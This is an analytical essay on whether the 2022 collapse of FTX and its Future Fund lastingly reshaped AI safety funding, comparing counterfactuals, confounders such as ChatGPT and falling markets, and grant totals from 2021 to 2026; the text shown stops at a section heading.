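# Did the FTX collapse lastingly reshape the AI safety field?

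## What did AI safety lose when FTX collapsed?

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded in 2019, was once valued at $32 billion. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, after customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and it could not pay them. Earlier that year, FTX had become one of the largest new sources of money for AI safety, a small research field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe. Most of the grants came through a charity, the FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022 and closed with the exchange less than nine months later. People in the field have disagreed ever since about which consequences lasted, and part of the disagreement is over how much there was to lose.

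### Who paid for AI safety in 2022

AI safety researchers study how to make AI systems do what people intend, and how to notice when they don't. Some look inside neural networks to work out what the networks compute. Others test models for dangerous abilities or for ways an attacker could trick them, and still others work on rules for companies and governments. In 2022, "AI safety" usually meant work on future systems powerful enough to threaten humanity, as Kahn explained in *Why Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research* (2022). "AI ethics" meant work on harms that software already caused, such as racial bias, and the two camps were on bad terms.

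Companies that build AI models paid for some safety research themselves, probably tens of millions of dollars a year in total. Outside the companies, the field depended mostly on philanthropists, most of whom had ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to do the most good they can with their money and time. Its co-founder Will MacAskill and his fellow philosopher Toby Ord had steered part of the movement towards the interests of future generations. This gave rise to "longtermist" funding, which is meant to improve the far future, chiefly by reducing the risk of catastrophes from AI, pandemics and similar threats.

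Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was the largest funder. It directs most of the money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is a grant process funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn, who made his first fortune with Skype. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes much smaller grants, typically around $25,000, often to individuals who want to learn the field or do independent research. About 40% of the LTFF's money in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy, so the field had fewer separate sources of money than funds.

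### The Future Fund, February to November 2022

Bankman-Fried said he had gone into finance to give his earnings away, a career plan that effective altruists had promoted as "earning to give". The Future Fund was the longtermist arm of his FTX Foundation. The foundation also ran programmes on climate, global poverty and animal welfare, according to the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Three colleagues, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, contributed alongside him. At its launch, the FTX Future Fund (2022) planned to distribute at least $100 million within the year and said it could in principle deploy up to $1 billion.

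Nick Beckstead, who had previously made grants at Open Philanthropy, ran the fund with a handful of staff. Their main aim for 2022 was to test fast ways of giving money away. One was an open call that gave applicants three weeks to apply. About 1,700 did, and the fund approved 69 (4%). Another was regranting. *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022) offered part-time grantmakers their own budgets, typically $250,000 to a few million dollars, on the theory that large funders often don't know where the best opportunities are. More than a hundred people eventually took part. Regrantors proposed grants, and the staff screened them for possible harms and conflicts of interest, usually answering within 72 hours. The staff also picked some grants themselves.

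By June 2022 the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, a total that ABI (2023) repeats in a summary of a Reuters report. AI received 76 grants worth about $20 million, roughly 15% of the money, compared with $34 million for effective altruism itself and $30 million for biological risks and recovery from catastrophe. More than half of the fund's total went to large grants that the staff chose, but only one of those was for AI. Around $11 million of the AI money instead went through regrantors, and another $5 million through the open call. Across all causes, about two thirds of the regrants were for less than $50,000.

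Recipients included Ought, a nonprofit that received $5 million to build an AI research assistant called Elicit. A training programme for students got $490,000, and the organisers of prizes at a computer vision conference got $30,000. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a newsletter item DeepLearning.AI published the month after the bankruptcy, adds $1.5 million for research at Cornell University and $1.25 million for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend.

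FTX collapsed in about a week. Early in November the news outlet CoinDesk described a possible conflict of interest between FTX and Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. Customers started to withdraw their deposits, much of which FTX had already spent, invested or given away. The whole Future Fund team resigned on Thursday 10 November. Several later accounts date the resignation to Friday, but Fortune (2022) had reported it by 8 a.m. that day. In their statement, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues questioned the integrity of the businesses behind the fund and warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen days later.

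### Money paid, promised and expected

Figures for the loss range from about $30 million to $1 billion a year. They differ so much because they count different things, which can include grants already paid, grants promised but not yet paid, and money that nobody had promised but people in the field expected.

The best available figure for the fund's grants to AI safety alone is about $32 million from February to August 2022, based on a count of its published grants. By comparison, Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, gave about $46 million to AI safety in the whole of 2023. The count leaves out anything after the start of August, because the bankruptcy put later payments at particular risk. It may still be too high, since the fund may not have finished paying every grant on the list.

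The totals for all causes show how wide the gap between awards and payments could be. *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) reports the fund's statement that it had awarded $160 million by 1 September. The EA Forum's *Future Fund* entry puts the grants it made at around $100 million, and press figures from before the collapse put the amount actually paid out through the fund at about $90 million. Gamboa (2022) gives $190 million, but that was the FTX Foundation's own claim and included other FTX-related charities. Nobody outside the estate seems to have a full account of the payments. The most likely explanation for most of the gap is that many grants were paid in instalments and the later ones never arrived.

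Two organisations outside AI safety illustrate the problem. The news organisation ProPublica (2022) was due $5 million over three years from a related family foundation. It had received $1.6 million when FTX failed, and decided to return it. The Future Fund listed $7.5 million for Our World in Data, a research site, but the site's director told Kahn that its trustees had turned the offer down after checking the donor, so the true figure was zero.

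The New York Times counted a much larger sum, more than $530 million that FTX had "given or promised" to over 70 AI-related organisations, and *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* repeats that figure. Of this, $500 million was an investment rather than a grant. FTX and its associates bought shares in Anthropic, a company that builds AI models and also studies how to make them safe, as part of a $580 million funding round that Bankman-Fried led. Anthropic could spend the money on training models as well as on safety research. When FTX failed, Anthropic kept the cash, and the shares became an asset for the bankruptcy estate to sell. Without that investment, about $30 million remains, which is also the amount the newsletter says the fund earmarked for AI safety. The agreement with the $32 million count is reassuring, though both figures probably come from the same published list of grants.

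Expected money is harder to estimate, and it was by far the largest of the three losses. Bankman-Fried had committed to giving away his whole fortune, once estimated at more than $22 billion. The launch announcement had said only that the fund could in principle deploy $1 billion in 2022, but by November Kahn was describing a promise of up to $1 billion a year. *FTX Future Fund and Longtermism* (2022) assumed that Open Philanthropy would soon give about $1 billion a year, a fifth of it to longtermist causes, and that other donors gave those causes a fifth as much as Open Philanthropy did. On those assumptions, the fund's minimum of $100 million would have raised longtermist giving by about two fifths.

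The expectation of FTX money could lead donors to give elsewhere. One donor wrote in October 2022 that he was leaning towards animal welfare for his end-of-year gift because the Future Fund and SFF were funding longtermist causes, which no longer looked short of money. A month later he was asking how to reconsider. The expected funding presumably also shaped some people's decisions about jobs and new organisations, although it is difficult to count the people who would otherwise have chosen differently.

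### Clawbacks

For two years, even grantees that had already been paid had reason to be cautious and leave some of the money unspent, because FTX's bankruptcy estate could demand it back to share among creditors. Such a demand is called a clawback. Under US law the estate could seek to recover payments made in the 90 days before the filing, from about 11 August 2022. It could also seek payments from the previous two years if it alleged that FTX had moved assets out of its creditors' reach, and innocent recipients were not automatically exempt. According to ABI, some researchers tried to repay their grants before anyone could order them to. During Bankman-Fried's trial, Nover reported in *Hard Numbers* that the estate was looking at $6.5 million received by the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit. That is equal to about a fifth of all the AI safety grants in the $32 million count. The deadline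 for suing grantees passed in November 2024. According to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, the estate apparently did not extend it, so grantees should be safe unless they had already been sued or had signed an agreement to suspend the deadline. Recipients outside the United States may face longer limits under their own countries' laws.

### Three senses of a lasting effect

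The collapse hurt many people in the winter of 2022, but whether it reshaped the field depends on the kind of change one means.

The simplest change is in the field's size, meaning how many people work on AI safety and how much money they have, compared with what there would have been without the collapse. The field can recover from this, because new donors can replace old ones and organisations can hire again. If it grew more slowly for a year and then caught up, its size in 2026 would not reflect the collapse. But the slower year could still have mattered if important decisions about AI were made during it.

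Composition covers who funds the work, where people do it and what they work on. Totals would not show a change in composition. A field could regain every dollar and every researcher while the money came from fewer donors, or while people who might have worked independently took jobs at Anthropic or OpenAI.

The third sense concerns institutions and habits, such as whether charities check where a donor's wealth comes from and keep reserves, whether funders set money aside in advance, and whether researchers still call themselves effective altruists. These changes are the hardest to measure. They can outlast the people who made them, and they are not necessarily bad.

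In each case, an effect counts as lasting only if it is still visible years later and would not have happened without the collapse. The second condition is harder to establish.

### Compared with what?

The effect of the collapse is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. There are at least three possible accounts of what would have happened, and the estimated effect depends on which one is used.

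Most people who talk about what the field lost have Counterfactual A in mind, in which FTX stays solvent and gives as announced. If AI had kept its 15% share of the fund's grants, the announced range of $100 million to $1 billion would have meant $15 million to $150 million a year for AI safety, so almost any estimate of the loss under this counterfactual looks large.

But A is a better description of what people expected when they made their plans than a forecast of what FTX would have paid, for which it is weak because the fortune behind it was partly fictitious. ABI notes that federal prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of taking billions of dollars of customers' money to cover losses at Alameda. He denied it, and a jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023. Alameda most plausibly lost heavily when cryptocurrency prices fell in the spring and summer of 2022, the same months in which the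 Future Fund made most of its grants. An honest FTX would have had to admit those losses, and its owner would have been worth much less than the $24 billion that Gamboa cites as an estimate from earlier that year. Some of the wealth was real, such as the Anthropic shares, which later sold for more than FTX had paid. Still, there was no endowment to keep the giving going through a bad year. *Why didn't the FTX Foundation secure its bag* quotes a New York Times interview in which Bankman-Fried, asked about an endowment, called his giving "more of a pay-as-we-go thing" and said that he was not liquid enough for one.

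In counterfactual B, the Future Fund never existed. The field would have gone without the roughly $32 million, or however much of it FTX actually paid and nobody had to return, but no one would have started a project counting on a grant that never arrived. Compared with B, the FTX episode could even have left the field slightly larger, if some of the groups that started with FTX money survived.

How much larger depends on what other donors would have done, and there is some evidence that they would have stepped in. The fund's own staff expected that the best of the grants they picked themselves would mostly have found money anyway. In the discussion under the statement by Beckstead and colleagues, someone from Lightcone, an organisation that had taken a Future Fund grant, said that one reason for preferring Bankman-Fried's money was that it left other funders with more to spend elsewhere.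 I would not stretch this too far

 in the case of AI safety, where most of the money went through regrantors and the open call. The fund had set up both routes to find projects that other funders didn't know about, and small grants to unknown people are the ones least likely to have had another donor waiting.

In counterfactual C, the Future Fund is still founded, but FTX shrinks or closes without fraud. That would have been an ordinary event in 2022, when falling markets also reduced the money available to Open Philanthropy. The expected billions vanish in C, as they did in reality. But the fund could have wound down in an orderly way and paid at least some of what it had promised, grantees would have had much less to fear from clawbacks, and there would have been no scandal to attach to effective altruism or AI safety. Comparing C with what happened is therefore the best way to separate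 the effects of the fraud from those of losing a rich donor.

The choice among A, B and C matters most for the claim that the collapse left the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy. The claim is almost certainly true against A, because a second donor of similar size would have been giving every year. It is much weaker against B, since Open Philanthropy was already the largest funder before FTX arrived, and the collapse put the field back roughly where it had been in 2021. Under C, the second donor disappears even without a fraud, so the dependence returns anyway. The damage to the field's reputation, by contrast, hardly depends on how many billions Bankman-Fried really had, and is clearest against C.

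## What else changed for the field in the same months?

The three counterfactuals change only what happened to FTX and keep the rest of 2022 and 2023 the same. But in those months, OpenAI also released ChatGPT, the field's main donors lost a large part of their wealth, and the number of people and projects asking for money kept growing. Any of these could have caused changes that people blame on FTX.

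### ChatGPT and the policy events of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The release was unrelated to FTX's bankruptcy, but came so soon after it that almost any comparison of the field before and after the bankruptcy also compares it before and after ChatGPT.

Attention to AI risk took a few months to build. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It gathered more than 31,000 signatures, and MIT Technology Review's *What’s changed since the “pause AI” letter six months ago?* (2023) names Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio among the signatories. The companies carried on training. In May the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence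 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and this time the signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Governments followed in the autumn, when the United Kingdom hosted an AI Safety Summit, the US president issued an executive order on AI, and both countries announced AI safety institutes, public bodies that study and test advanced models. Japan set one up early in 2024. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) cited the three institutes as evidence that policymakers would now consider measures they would once have ruled out. Berger runs Open Philanthropy, which funded some of the groups that worked on the summit and the order, so he was not a neutral observer, but none of the institutes had existed a year earlier. Commercial investment grew even faster. In September 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4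 billion in Anthropic, more than a hundred times what the Future Fund had awarded to AI safety.

From early 2023, ChatGPT should have increased the number of people who wanted to work on AI safety and the number of jobs open to them in governments and companies. That growth would hide a loss from FTX in the field's totals. Researchers' moves into policy or frontier AI companies would also look like an effect of FTX, even though those employers would have attracted people whether or not anyone had lost a grant. Donations should have risen as well, but later. In March 2024 Berger still saw little philanthropic money for catastrophic AI risks apart from his own organisation's. ChatGPT could have helped or hurt the field's reputation, since public interest also brought sceptical press coverage of Open Philanthropy's influence on AI policy.

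Some of the field's gains from the ChatGPT boom in 2023 depended on money that donors had spent before it. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the May statement, had taken FTX money, and Berger argues that policymakers would have acted more slowly if his grantees had not already spent years on the subject.

### The fall in asset prices

FTX failed near the end of a bad year for almost all of AI safety's funders. Central banks raised interest rates to fight inflation, and investors sold risky assets. The Nasdaq, an index heavy in technology companies, lost 33.1% over 2022, according to the Inquirer's *Wall Street ends 2022 with biggest annual drop since 2008* (2022). Dustin Moskovitz still held a large stake in Meta, Facebook's parent company. Morningstar's *Just How Bad Was 2022’s Stock and Bond Market Performance?* puts the fall in Meta's shares at 64.2%, compared with 25.7% in their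 previous worst year. Bitcoin lost 60%, and the whole cryptocurrency market shrank by $1.4 trillion, according to Reuters' *Cryptoverse* (2022).

The cryptocurrency market had lost more than $1 trillion by the end of June 2022 (CoinDesk, 2022), months before FTX failed in November. On 5 July, *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022* reported that Open Philanthropy's available assets had fallen by about 40% since the end of 2021 (Berger and Favaloro, 2022). Berger later put the fall for the whole year at roughly half, so about four fifths of the loss came at least four months before FTX failed. By March 2024 the assets had regained half of the loss.

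Good Ventures' own assets fell much less. According to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, its total assets went from $4.38 billion in June 2021 to $4.00 billion in June 2022, a drop of 9%. They rose to $5.86 billion a year later, after the foundation had received $1.9 billion in new contributions, and to $7.94 billion by June 2024. The smaller drop is compatible with the larger ones because much of the wealth that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna intend to give away is held outside the foundation. Open Philanthropy plans its spending around the whole amount, so the 40% and 50% figures are the relevant ones for the effect on grants.

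Neither Open Philanthropy nor Jaan Tallinn gave less in 2022 than in 2021. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* reports more than $650 million in recommended grants, up from roughly $400 million in 2021. The organisation had planned to double the 2021 figure but changed course midway through the year because of the stock market. Tallinn, whose money comes partly from cryptocurrency, had pledged to give each year at least 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency. Ether's lowest price in 2022 was still above its price at the start of 2021, so his minimum rose from $14.4 million to $19.9 million. He reports giving $22 million in 2021 in *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* and $23 million in 2022 in *Jaan Tallinn's 2022 Philanthropy Overview*.

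Falling markets clearly cut planned growth, and the best evidence comes from outside AI safety. GiveWell, which recommends charities in global health, had tentatively expected $500 million from Open Philanthropy for 2022. That summer, it learned it would get $350 million. FTX can't explain that cut, because outsiders still believed the exchange was solvent and the Future Fund didn't focus on global health. If markets affected AI safety in the same way, budgets should have tightened from the middle of 2022 and loosened again during 2023.

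The fall in prices was not fully independent of the collapse, though, since it probably caused many of Alameda's losses.

### More people asking for money

AI safety had been growing quickly for years. By rough estimates, the number of full-time-equivalent technical researchers grew from about 20 at the end of 2016 to about 300 in September 2022, or around 60% a year. Open Philanthropy's grants for reducing global catastrophic risks, which include risks from AI and pandemics, grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022. Berger estimated that the supply of projects good enough to fund had recently been growing by about 50% a year, though perhaps more slowly by early 2024.

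Growth like this makes grants harder to get even if no donor leaves. If a funder has a fixed budget and the number of equally good projects rises by half each year, the share it can fund falls to two thirds of its original level after one year and to 54% after eighteen months. Open Philanthropy's budget was growing, so the actual effect was smaller, but it would have continued with or without FTX. Competition should have increased gradually, with no jump in any particular month.

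Some of the demand for funding came from FTX. The Future Fund's open call had encouraged many people to write up their plans, and after November they had to look for money elsewhere. In 2023, two small new funding schemes drew hundreds of applications: Lightspeed Grants received about 600 and the Nonlinear Network about 500. Stranded FTX grantees could account for many of these, but people worried by ChatGPT or ordinary growth could too, and the totals alone don't show how much each contributed.

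The field also had too few people to assess applications. Open Philanthropy's catastrophic-risk grants grew sevenfold, while the staff who handled them only doubled. If a project waited months for an answer in 2023, the delay may have been due to this shortage of staff rather than a lack of money.

### Why Open Philanthropy raised its bar

In the week FTX failed, Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist grants, including those for AI safety, and hoped the pause would last about a month. It had no investments in FTX. It promised to honour its existing commitments and kept making some urgent grants, especially small ones. It also announced that it would raise its funding bar, the minimum expected value for money it requires of a grant, but did not yet know by how much.

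One reason was that, without the FTX Future Fund, more projects would apply to Open Philanthropy, which could then fund a smaller share of them. But Open Philanthropy also concluded in the statement that the bar needed to rise because of the markets "and other factors". Its capital had fallen over the previous year. The longtermist community and the rate of spending were growing, and it expected both to continue. None of those reasons depended on FTX's failure, so by the funder's own account some increase was due anyway.

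Open Philanthropy did not say in the statement how much each reason mattered. It adjusted its bar for global health in the middle of 2022, when the markets fell. It announced the longtermist pause only when FTX collapsed, although it had known about the 40% loss since July at the latest. This timing is fairly good evidence that the collapse determined the date of the pause. It is weaker evidence about the size of the increase, because a funder forced to review its budget quickly will deal with its older problems at the same time.

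Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, explained on the EA Forum early in 2023 how it had set the new bar. Staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months by value for money, including some made by FTX-linked funders. They then estimated how much Open Philanthropy could spend each year if its longtermist capital was to last 20 to 50 years, and used that as a guide to how far down the list it could afford to fund. About 40% of its own past longtermist grantmaking, by dollars, would clearly have met the new bar, and another 30% would have met it under some conditions. Karnofsky's best single estimate of the share that would have qualified was 55%. He attributed the change to the decline in other funding and the growth of the field. The fall in Open Philanthropy's own assets also affected the result, through the spending estimate.

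But the collapse also gave Open Philanthropy a reason to spend more on catastrophic risks. It had expected the Future Fund to give away tens of billions of dollars eventually, and Berger writes that losing this cut the expected future funding for these risks by more than half. Where it lacks better data, Open Philanthropy assumes that the value of funding grows with the logarithm of the total, so halving the total doubles what the next dollar achieves. Partly for this reason, it aimed to double its spending on catastrophic risks over a few years, provided it could do so without lowering its bar for grants.

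Open Philanthropy kept the higher funding bar even though its assets had recovered half their losses. If the markets had been the main reason for the increase, at least part of it would probably have been temporary. The loss of FTX and the growth of the field better explain a lasting increase. Some of the increase was also a return to normal, since Berger says Open Philanthropy had lowered its bar before the collapse because FTX's promises made money look plentiful.

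### Evidence that could separate the causes

The four causes overlap, but each should leave a different pattern.

| Cause | When its effect should appear | Money for AI safety grants | People and projects seeking grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTX's collapse | Suddenly, from November 2022 | Down, most of all for Future Fund grantees | Up at other funders |
| Falling asset prices | From spring 2022, easing in 2023 | Down against plans, in global health too | Little change |
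| Earlier growth of the field | Gradually, from years before | Spread over more projects | Up steadily |
| ChatGPT | From early 2023 | Up, after a delay | Up |

A sharp change in November 2022 would be evidence against falling markets or steady growth as the cause, but it would not rule out ChatGPT. Monthly figures wouldn't help much, because funders take months to approve grants and people take months to change jobs. Nobody seems to have published a test for such a change in AI safety's grants, jobs or new organisations. The closest thing is the dispute over when effective altruism's popularity began to decline. Open Philanthropy's total spending up to 2022 correlated only weakly with estimates of Moskovitz's wealth, so the markets alone are a poor guide to what it gave in a particular year.

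A better test would compare Future Fund grantees with similar groups that had never taken its money. It would measure how much each group's staff or budget changed between, say, mid-2022 and the end of 2023, then subtract the comparison groups' average change from the grantees' average. ChatGPT and the markets affected both sets of groups, so most of their influence should cancel out. Applicants that narrowly missed a grant in the open call would make a reasonable comparison. Another option is to compare grantees that had received all their money with those still owed instalments, since the Future Fund had judged both worth funding.

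The result would probably understate the damage. When FTX grantees applied to other funders, they competed with the comparison groups and may have taken money from them. The test would also miss people who had never applied to the Future Fund but had planned around its expected billions. No one appears to have run the test, although Open Philanthropy has some of the material for it. Open Philanthropy ranked grants by FTX-linked funders alongside its own, but Karnofsky published the share that met the new bar only for Open Philanthropy's grants.

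It would also help to look for changes opposite to those the ChatGPT boom would be expected to cause. If the number of independent researchers fell in 2023 while interest in their subject soared, ChatGPT would be an unlikely cause unless they had left for jobs it created. Nobody has looked for such changes systematically, but one case is suggestive. Open Philanthropy's grants for catastrophic risks hardly increased in 2023, although demand for AI safety work plainly grew. The loss of FTX doesn't explain this very well, because it gave Open Philanthropy more good projects to choose from, and Berger says the year's expansion went into hiring staff.

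This kind of evidence can't separate the effects of FTX's collapse and ChatGPT's release on the move towards policy and frontier AI companies, because both would have pushed in the same direction. That would require comparing the careers of researchers who lost Future Fund money with those of similar researchers who had never depended on it, to see whether the first group joined companies or policy organisations more often.

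## Did the money come back?

The money did come back. Funding is the easiest part of the recovery to trace, because grants leave better public records than career moves do. In 2025 one team at the largest funder gave more to AI safety than all the major funders together had given in 2022, and for 2026 that funder expected to commit about thirty times what the Future Fund had awarded. The open questions are how large the shortfall was in between and how long it lasted.

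### A series from 2021 to 2026

No single source covers all six years. The best figures for the early years come from a count of AI safety grants in the funders' public databases, the same count that puts the Future Fund's total at $32 million. An early edition gave totals of about $91 million for 2021 and $119 million for 2022. For 2023, the count shows about $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from SFF and $4 million from the LTFF, or $80 million from the three combined. The total for 2024 is $111 million, including $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy.

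The later figures come from two other sources. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives the funder's own totals for technical safety, security and field-building, which includes training programmes and courses. Manifund, which runs a website where people post funding proposals publicly, profiles 13 funders in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November 2026. The bulletin's entries for 2025 add up to about $566 million, and its expected figures for 2026 to about $1.85 billion.

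| Year | Major funders together | Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving, public grants | The same funder's own total | SFF's own total, all causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $91M | – | – | – |
| 2022 | $119M, with $32M from the Future Fund | – | – | – |
| 2023 | at least $80M | $46M | – | $33M |
| 2024 | $111M | $64M | $168M | $41M |
| 2025 | $566M (Manifund) | $409M | $351M | $35M |
| 2026 | $1.85B expected (Manifund) | $287M by mid-October | over $1B expected | $64M |

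The 2026 row is partly a forecast. In May, Coefficient Giving's staff expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures that year, and by September the organisation was on track to commit more. Manifund's total also includes its estimate of $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. As of 1 November, the foundation had not published a list of its AI grants.

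### Why the rows don't join up

The first column shows giving rising fivefold in 2025, mostly because it switches from one compiler's figures to another's. Coefficient Giving's own total, which uses one definition throughout, only doubled.

Funding totals differ partly because their compilers define AI safety differently. Open Philanthropy has three totals for 2024. Its technical AI safety team gave $46 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The count of public grants has $64 million (its 2023 figure is also $46 million, by coincidence), and Open Philanthropy's own broader category has $168 million. For 2025 the technical team's figure is $157 million, while Manifund found $409 million in the public database by adding up every grant from two funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general. Totals for SFF differ too. The count attributes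 $13.2 million of SFF's 2024 grants to AI safety, out of $19.9 million for all causes, but the chart on SFF's homepage has $41 million for that year.

Compilers also have to decide whether to include spending by companies and governments. One early estimate for 2024 was $189 million, above the eventual $111 million. The early estimate included $30 million for AI companies' own safety work and $20 million for a UK government taskforce.

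Large grants distort yearly totals because they often cover several years but are usually recorded in one. Coefficient Giving has recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab. Recorded all at once, the two grants add about $138 million to a single year. Spread evenly, they add about $58 million a year while both are running. The total can therefore rise before the spending does, and a year with few new grants can look worse than it was for organisations still spending old ones. The count leaves out an extreme case, the cryptocurrency that the Future of Life Institute received in 2021, which was worth $665 million at the time. Including it would make the 2021 total higher than that of any later year before 2026, although the institute's grants in 2025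 came to only $7 million.

Some grants never reach the public record, or reach it late. Coefficient Giving says it committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, but its public database listed only $287 million for the whole of 2026 up to mid-October. Manifund noticed that a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, was missing from it. The 2025 total for one of the two funds also fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks, apparently because staff had re-dated or reclassified some grants. Small funders' records have gaps too. In the LTFF's report for January 2022 to April 2023, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note that 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million, asked for no public write-up.

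Adding up funders' grants can count the same dollar twice, because some funders give to others. In 2023 the LTFF made $6.7 million in grants and received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy, so a simple sum would count nearly half of the LTFF's giving twice. The count removes those transfers. Manifund's sums include them, and such transfers had grown by 2026. Coefficient Giving had given $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes grants itself, and Dustin Moskovitz was paying for $29 million of SFF's main round. Manifund thinks the overlap is too small to change the overall picture, which seems right for a total near $2 billion.

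Shortly before it changed its name to Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy published *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). The post puts climate philanthropy at about $9–15 billion in 2023, and estimates that this was about 20 times the philanthropic funding for AI safety and security in 2024. Dividing by 20 gives $450 million to $750 million, which is four to seven times the $111 million in the count for 2024. Policy work, private donors and unpublished grants presumably make up much of the difference, but the post doesn't list the grants behind its ratio.

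Manifund's staff have tried to fill the gaps with a database called Trace. The launch post, *Announcing Trace*, describes $2.8 billion of AI safety funding since 2003, from more than 700 funders. Trace is the widest collection so far, but it is poorly suited to settling which of the other totals is right. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels and that the totals for funders that don't report any are guesses. Measuring growth within one series is more reliable than comparing two series.

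### How much went missing

Under counterfactual A, where FTX stays solvent and keeps giving, the missing money is whatever the Future Fund would have awarded to AI safety after 2022. The fund awarded the field about $32 million in roughly six months. At that rate, it would have awarded about $64 million a year, or about $190 million from 2023 to 2025.

That was a large sum for a field whose major funders gave about $80 million in 2023, but it was modest by later standards. Coefficient Giving committed a little less than twice as much to technical safety, security and field-building in 2025, and expected to commit more than five times as much in 2026. It committed nearly twice as much in August 2026 alone.

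The estimate could be too high or too low. Some of the $32 million came from the open call, which the Future Fund had no plans to repeat soon. But the fund had also set aside more than $100 million for its regrantors, who had used only $31 million of it, across all causes, by mid-June.

The fund announced a range of $100 million to $1 billion, so the loss could have been much smaller or much larger. In *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), the FTX Future Fund asked for projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. About 15% of its money went to AI at first, but that share would probably have risen after ChatGPT, as it did elsewhere. Roughly $29 million of the $34 million that SFF recommended in 2025 went to AI. The last row below uses a guess that half of the fund's giving would have gone to AI.

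| Assumed giving by the Future Fund | To AI safety each year | Missing, 2023–2025 | As a share of Coefficient Giving's $351M in 2025 | As a share of $1B in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100M a year, 15% to AI | $15M | $45M | 13% | 5% |
| The pace of 2022 continues | $64M | $192M | 55% | 19% |
| $1B a year, 15% to AI | $150M | $450M | 128% | 45% |
| $1B a year, half to AI | $500M | $1.5B | 427% | 150% |

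The announced minimum understates the fund's pace, because the fund had already passed $100 million by June. The $1 billion rows depend on a fortune that FTX's owners probably didn't have, so the second row is the most useful measure of what grantees lost. Under counterfactual B, in which the fund never existed, no money is missing.

These are gross losses. The net loss was smaller, because if FTX had kept giving, other donors might have left some projects to it, and Open Philanthropy would have had less reason to plan to double its grants for catastrophic risks.

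### Dating the recovery

The lower of two possible standards for recovery is the level of giving in 2022. By the grant count, the field had almost returned to that level by 2024, with $111 million against $119 million, a difference well within the count's error. The 2022 total included $32 million from the Future Fund. Other funders gave about $87 million that year, so their own giving had risen by 2024. A separate set of figures shows a similar pattern. In 2025, Jacco, a contributor to the EA Forum, compiled inflation-adjusted grants for effective altruist causes. One reader calculated from them that longtermist grants, which include biosecurity, were 13% lower in 2024 than in 2022. Jacco had first seen a steady decline in the movement's funding since FTX, but withdrew that reading after adding funders missing from the original data.

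Funding had clearly passed its 2022 level by 2025. Even by the narrowest definition, which includes only grants from its technical safety team, Open Philanthropy gave $157 million that year, more than the count's 2022 total for all major funders combined.

The higher standard is the path that people expected before the collapse, and testing it requires a series that continues past 2024 with the same definition. One rough method is to raise the count's last figure for Open Philanthropy, $63.6 million, at the rate of the funder's own total, which grew 2.1-fold in 2025 and should grow at least 2.8-fold in 2026. That gives $133 million for 2025 and $379 million for 2026. Adding $48 million for all other donors, their combined 2024 level, brings the totals to $181 million and $426 million. These estimates are low because other donors grew too.

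The expected path assumes that the other funders' $87 million would have kept rising by $13 million a year, the average annual increase in the count, and adds the Future Fund's money. If the fund had given $15 million a year to AI safety, the path would reach $141 million in 2025, and actual giving passed that level the same year. At $64 million a year, the path reaches $190 million in 2025, slightly above the low estimate of actual giving, and actual giving overtakes it in 2026. At $150 million a year, actual giving also overtakes the path in 2026. At $500 million a year, the path reaches $639 million in 2026, and actual giving remains below it. If Manifund's figures for the other donors replaced the flat $48 million, actual giving would overtake the path in 2025 in the two middle cases, though Manifund uses a wider definition.

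Funding for AI safety passed its 2022 level in 2024 or 2025, and about a year later it passed most versions of the path expected before the collapse. People who had also expected faster growth from the other funders would say it took longer to reach that path.

Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to have foreseen the size of the final jump. Early in 2025, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) described Good Ventures as already approaching the level of spending that suited its founders' plans. A year later, Berger warned in his annual letter that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because staff might spend their time starting new organisations instead. Six months later, the year's total was on track to be nearly three times the 2025 figure. Coefficient Giving's main explanations, that powerful AI looked closer and that more philanthropic money might soon arrive,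 were unrelated to FTX.

### Was that fast?

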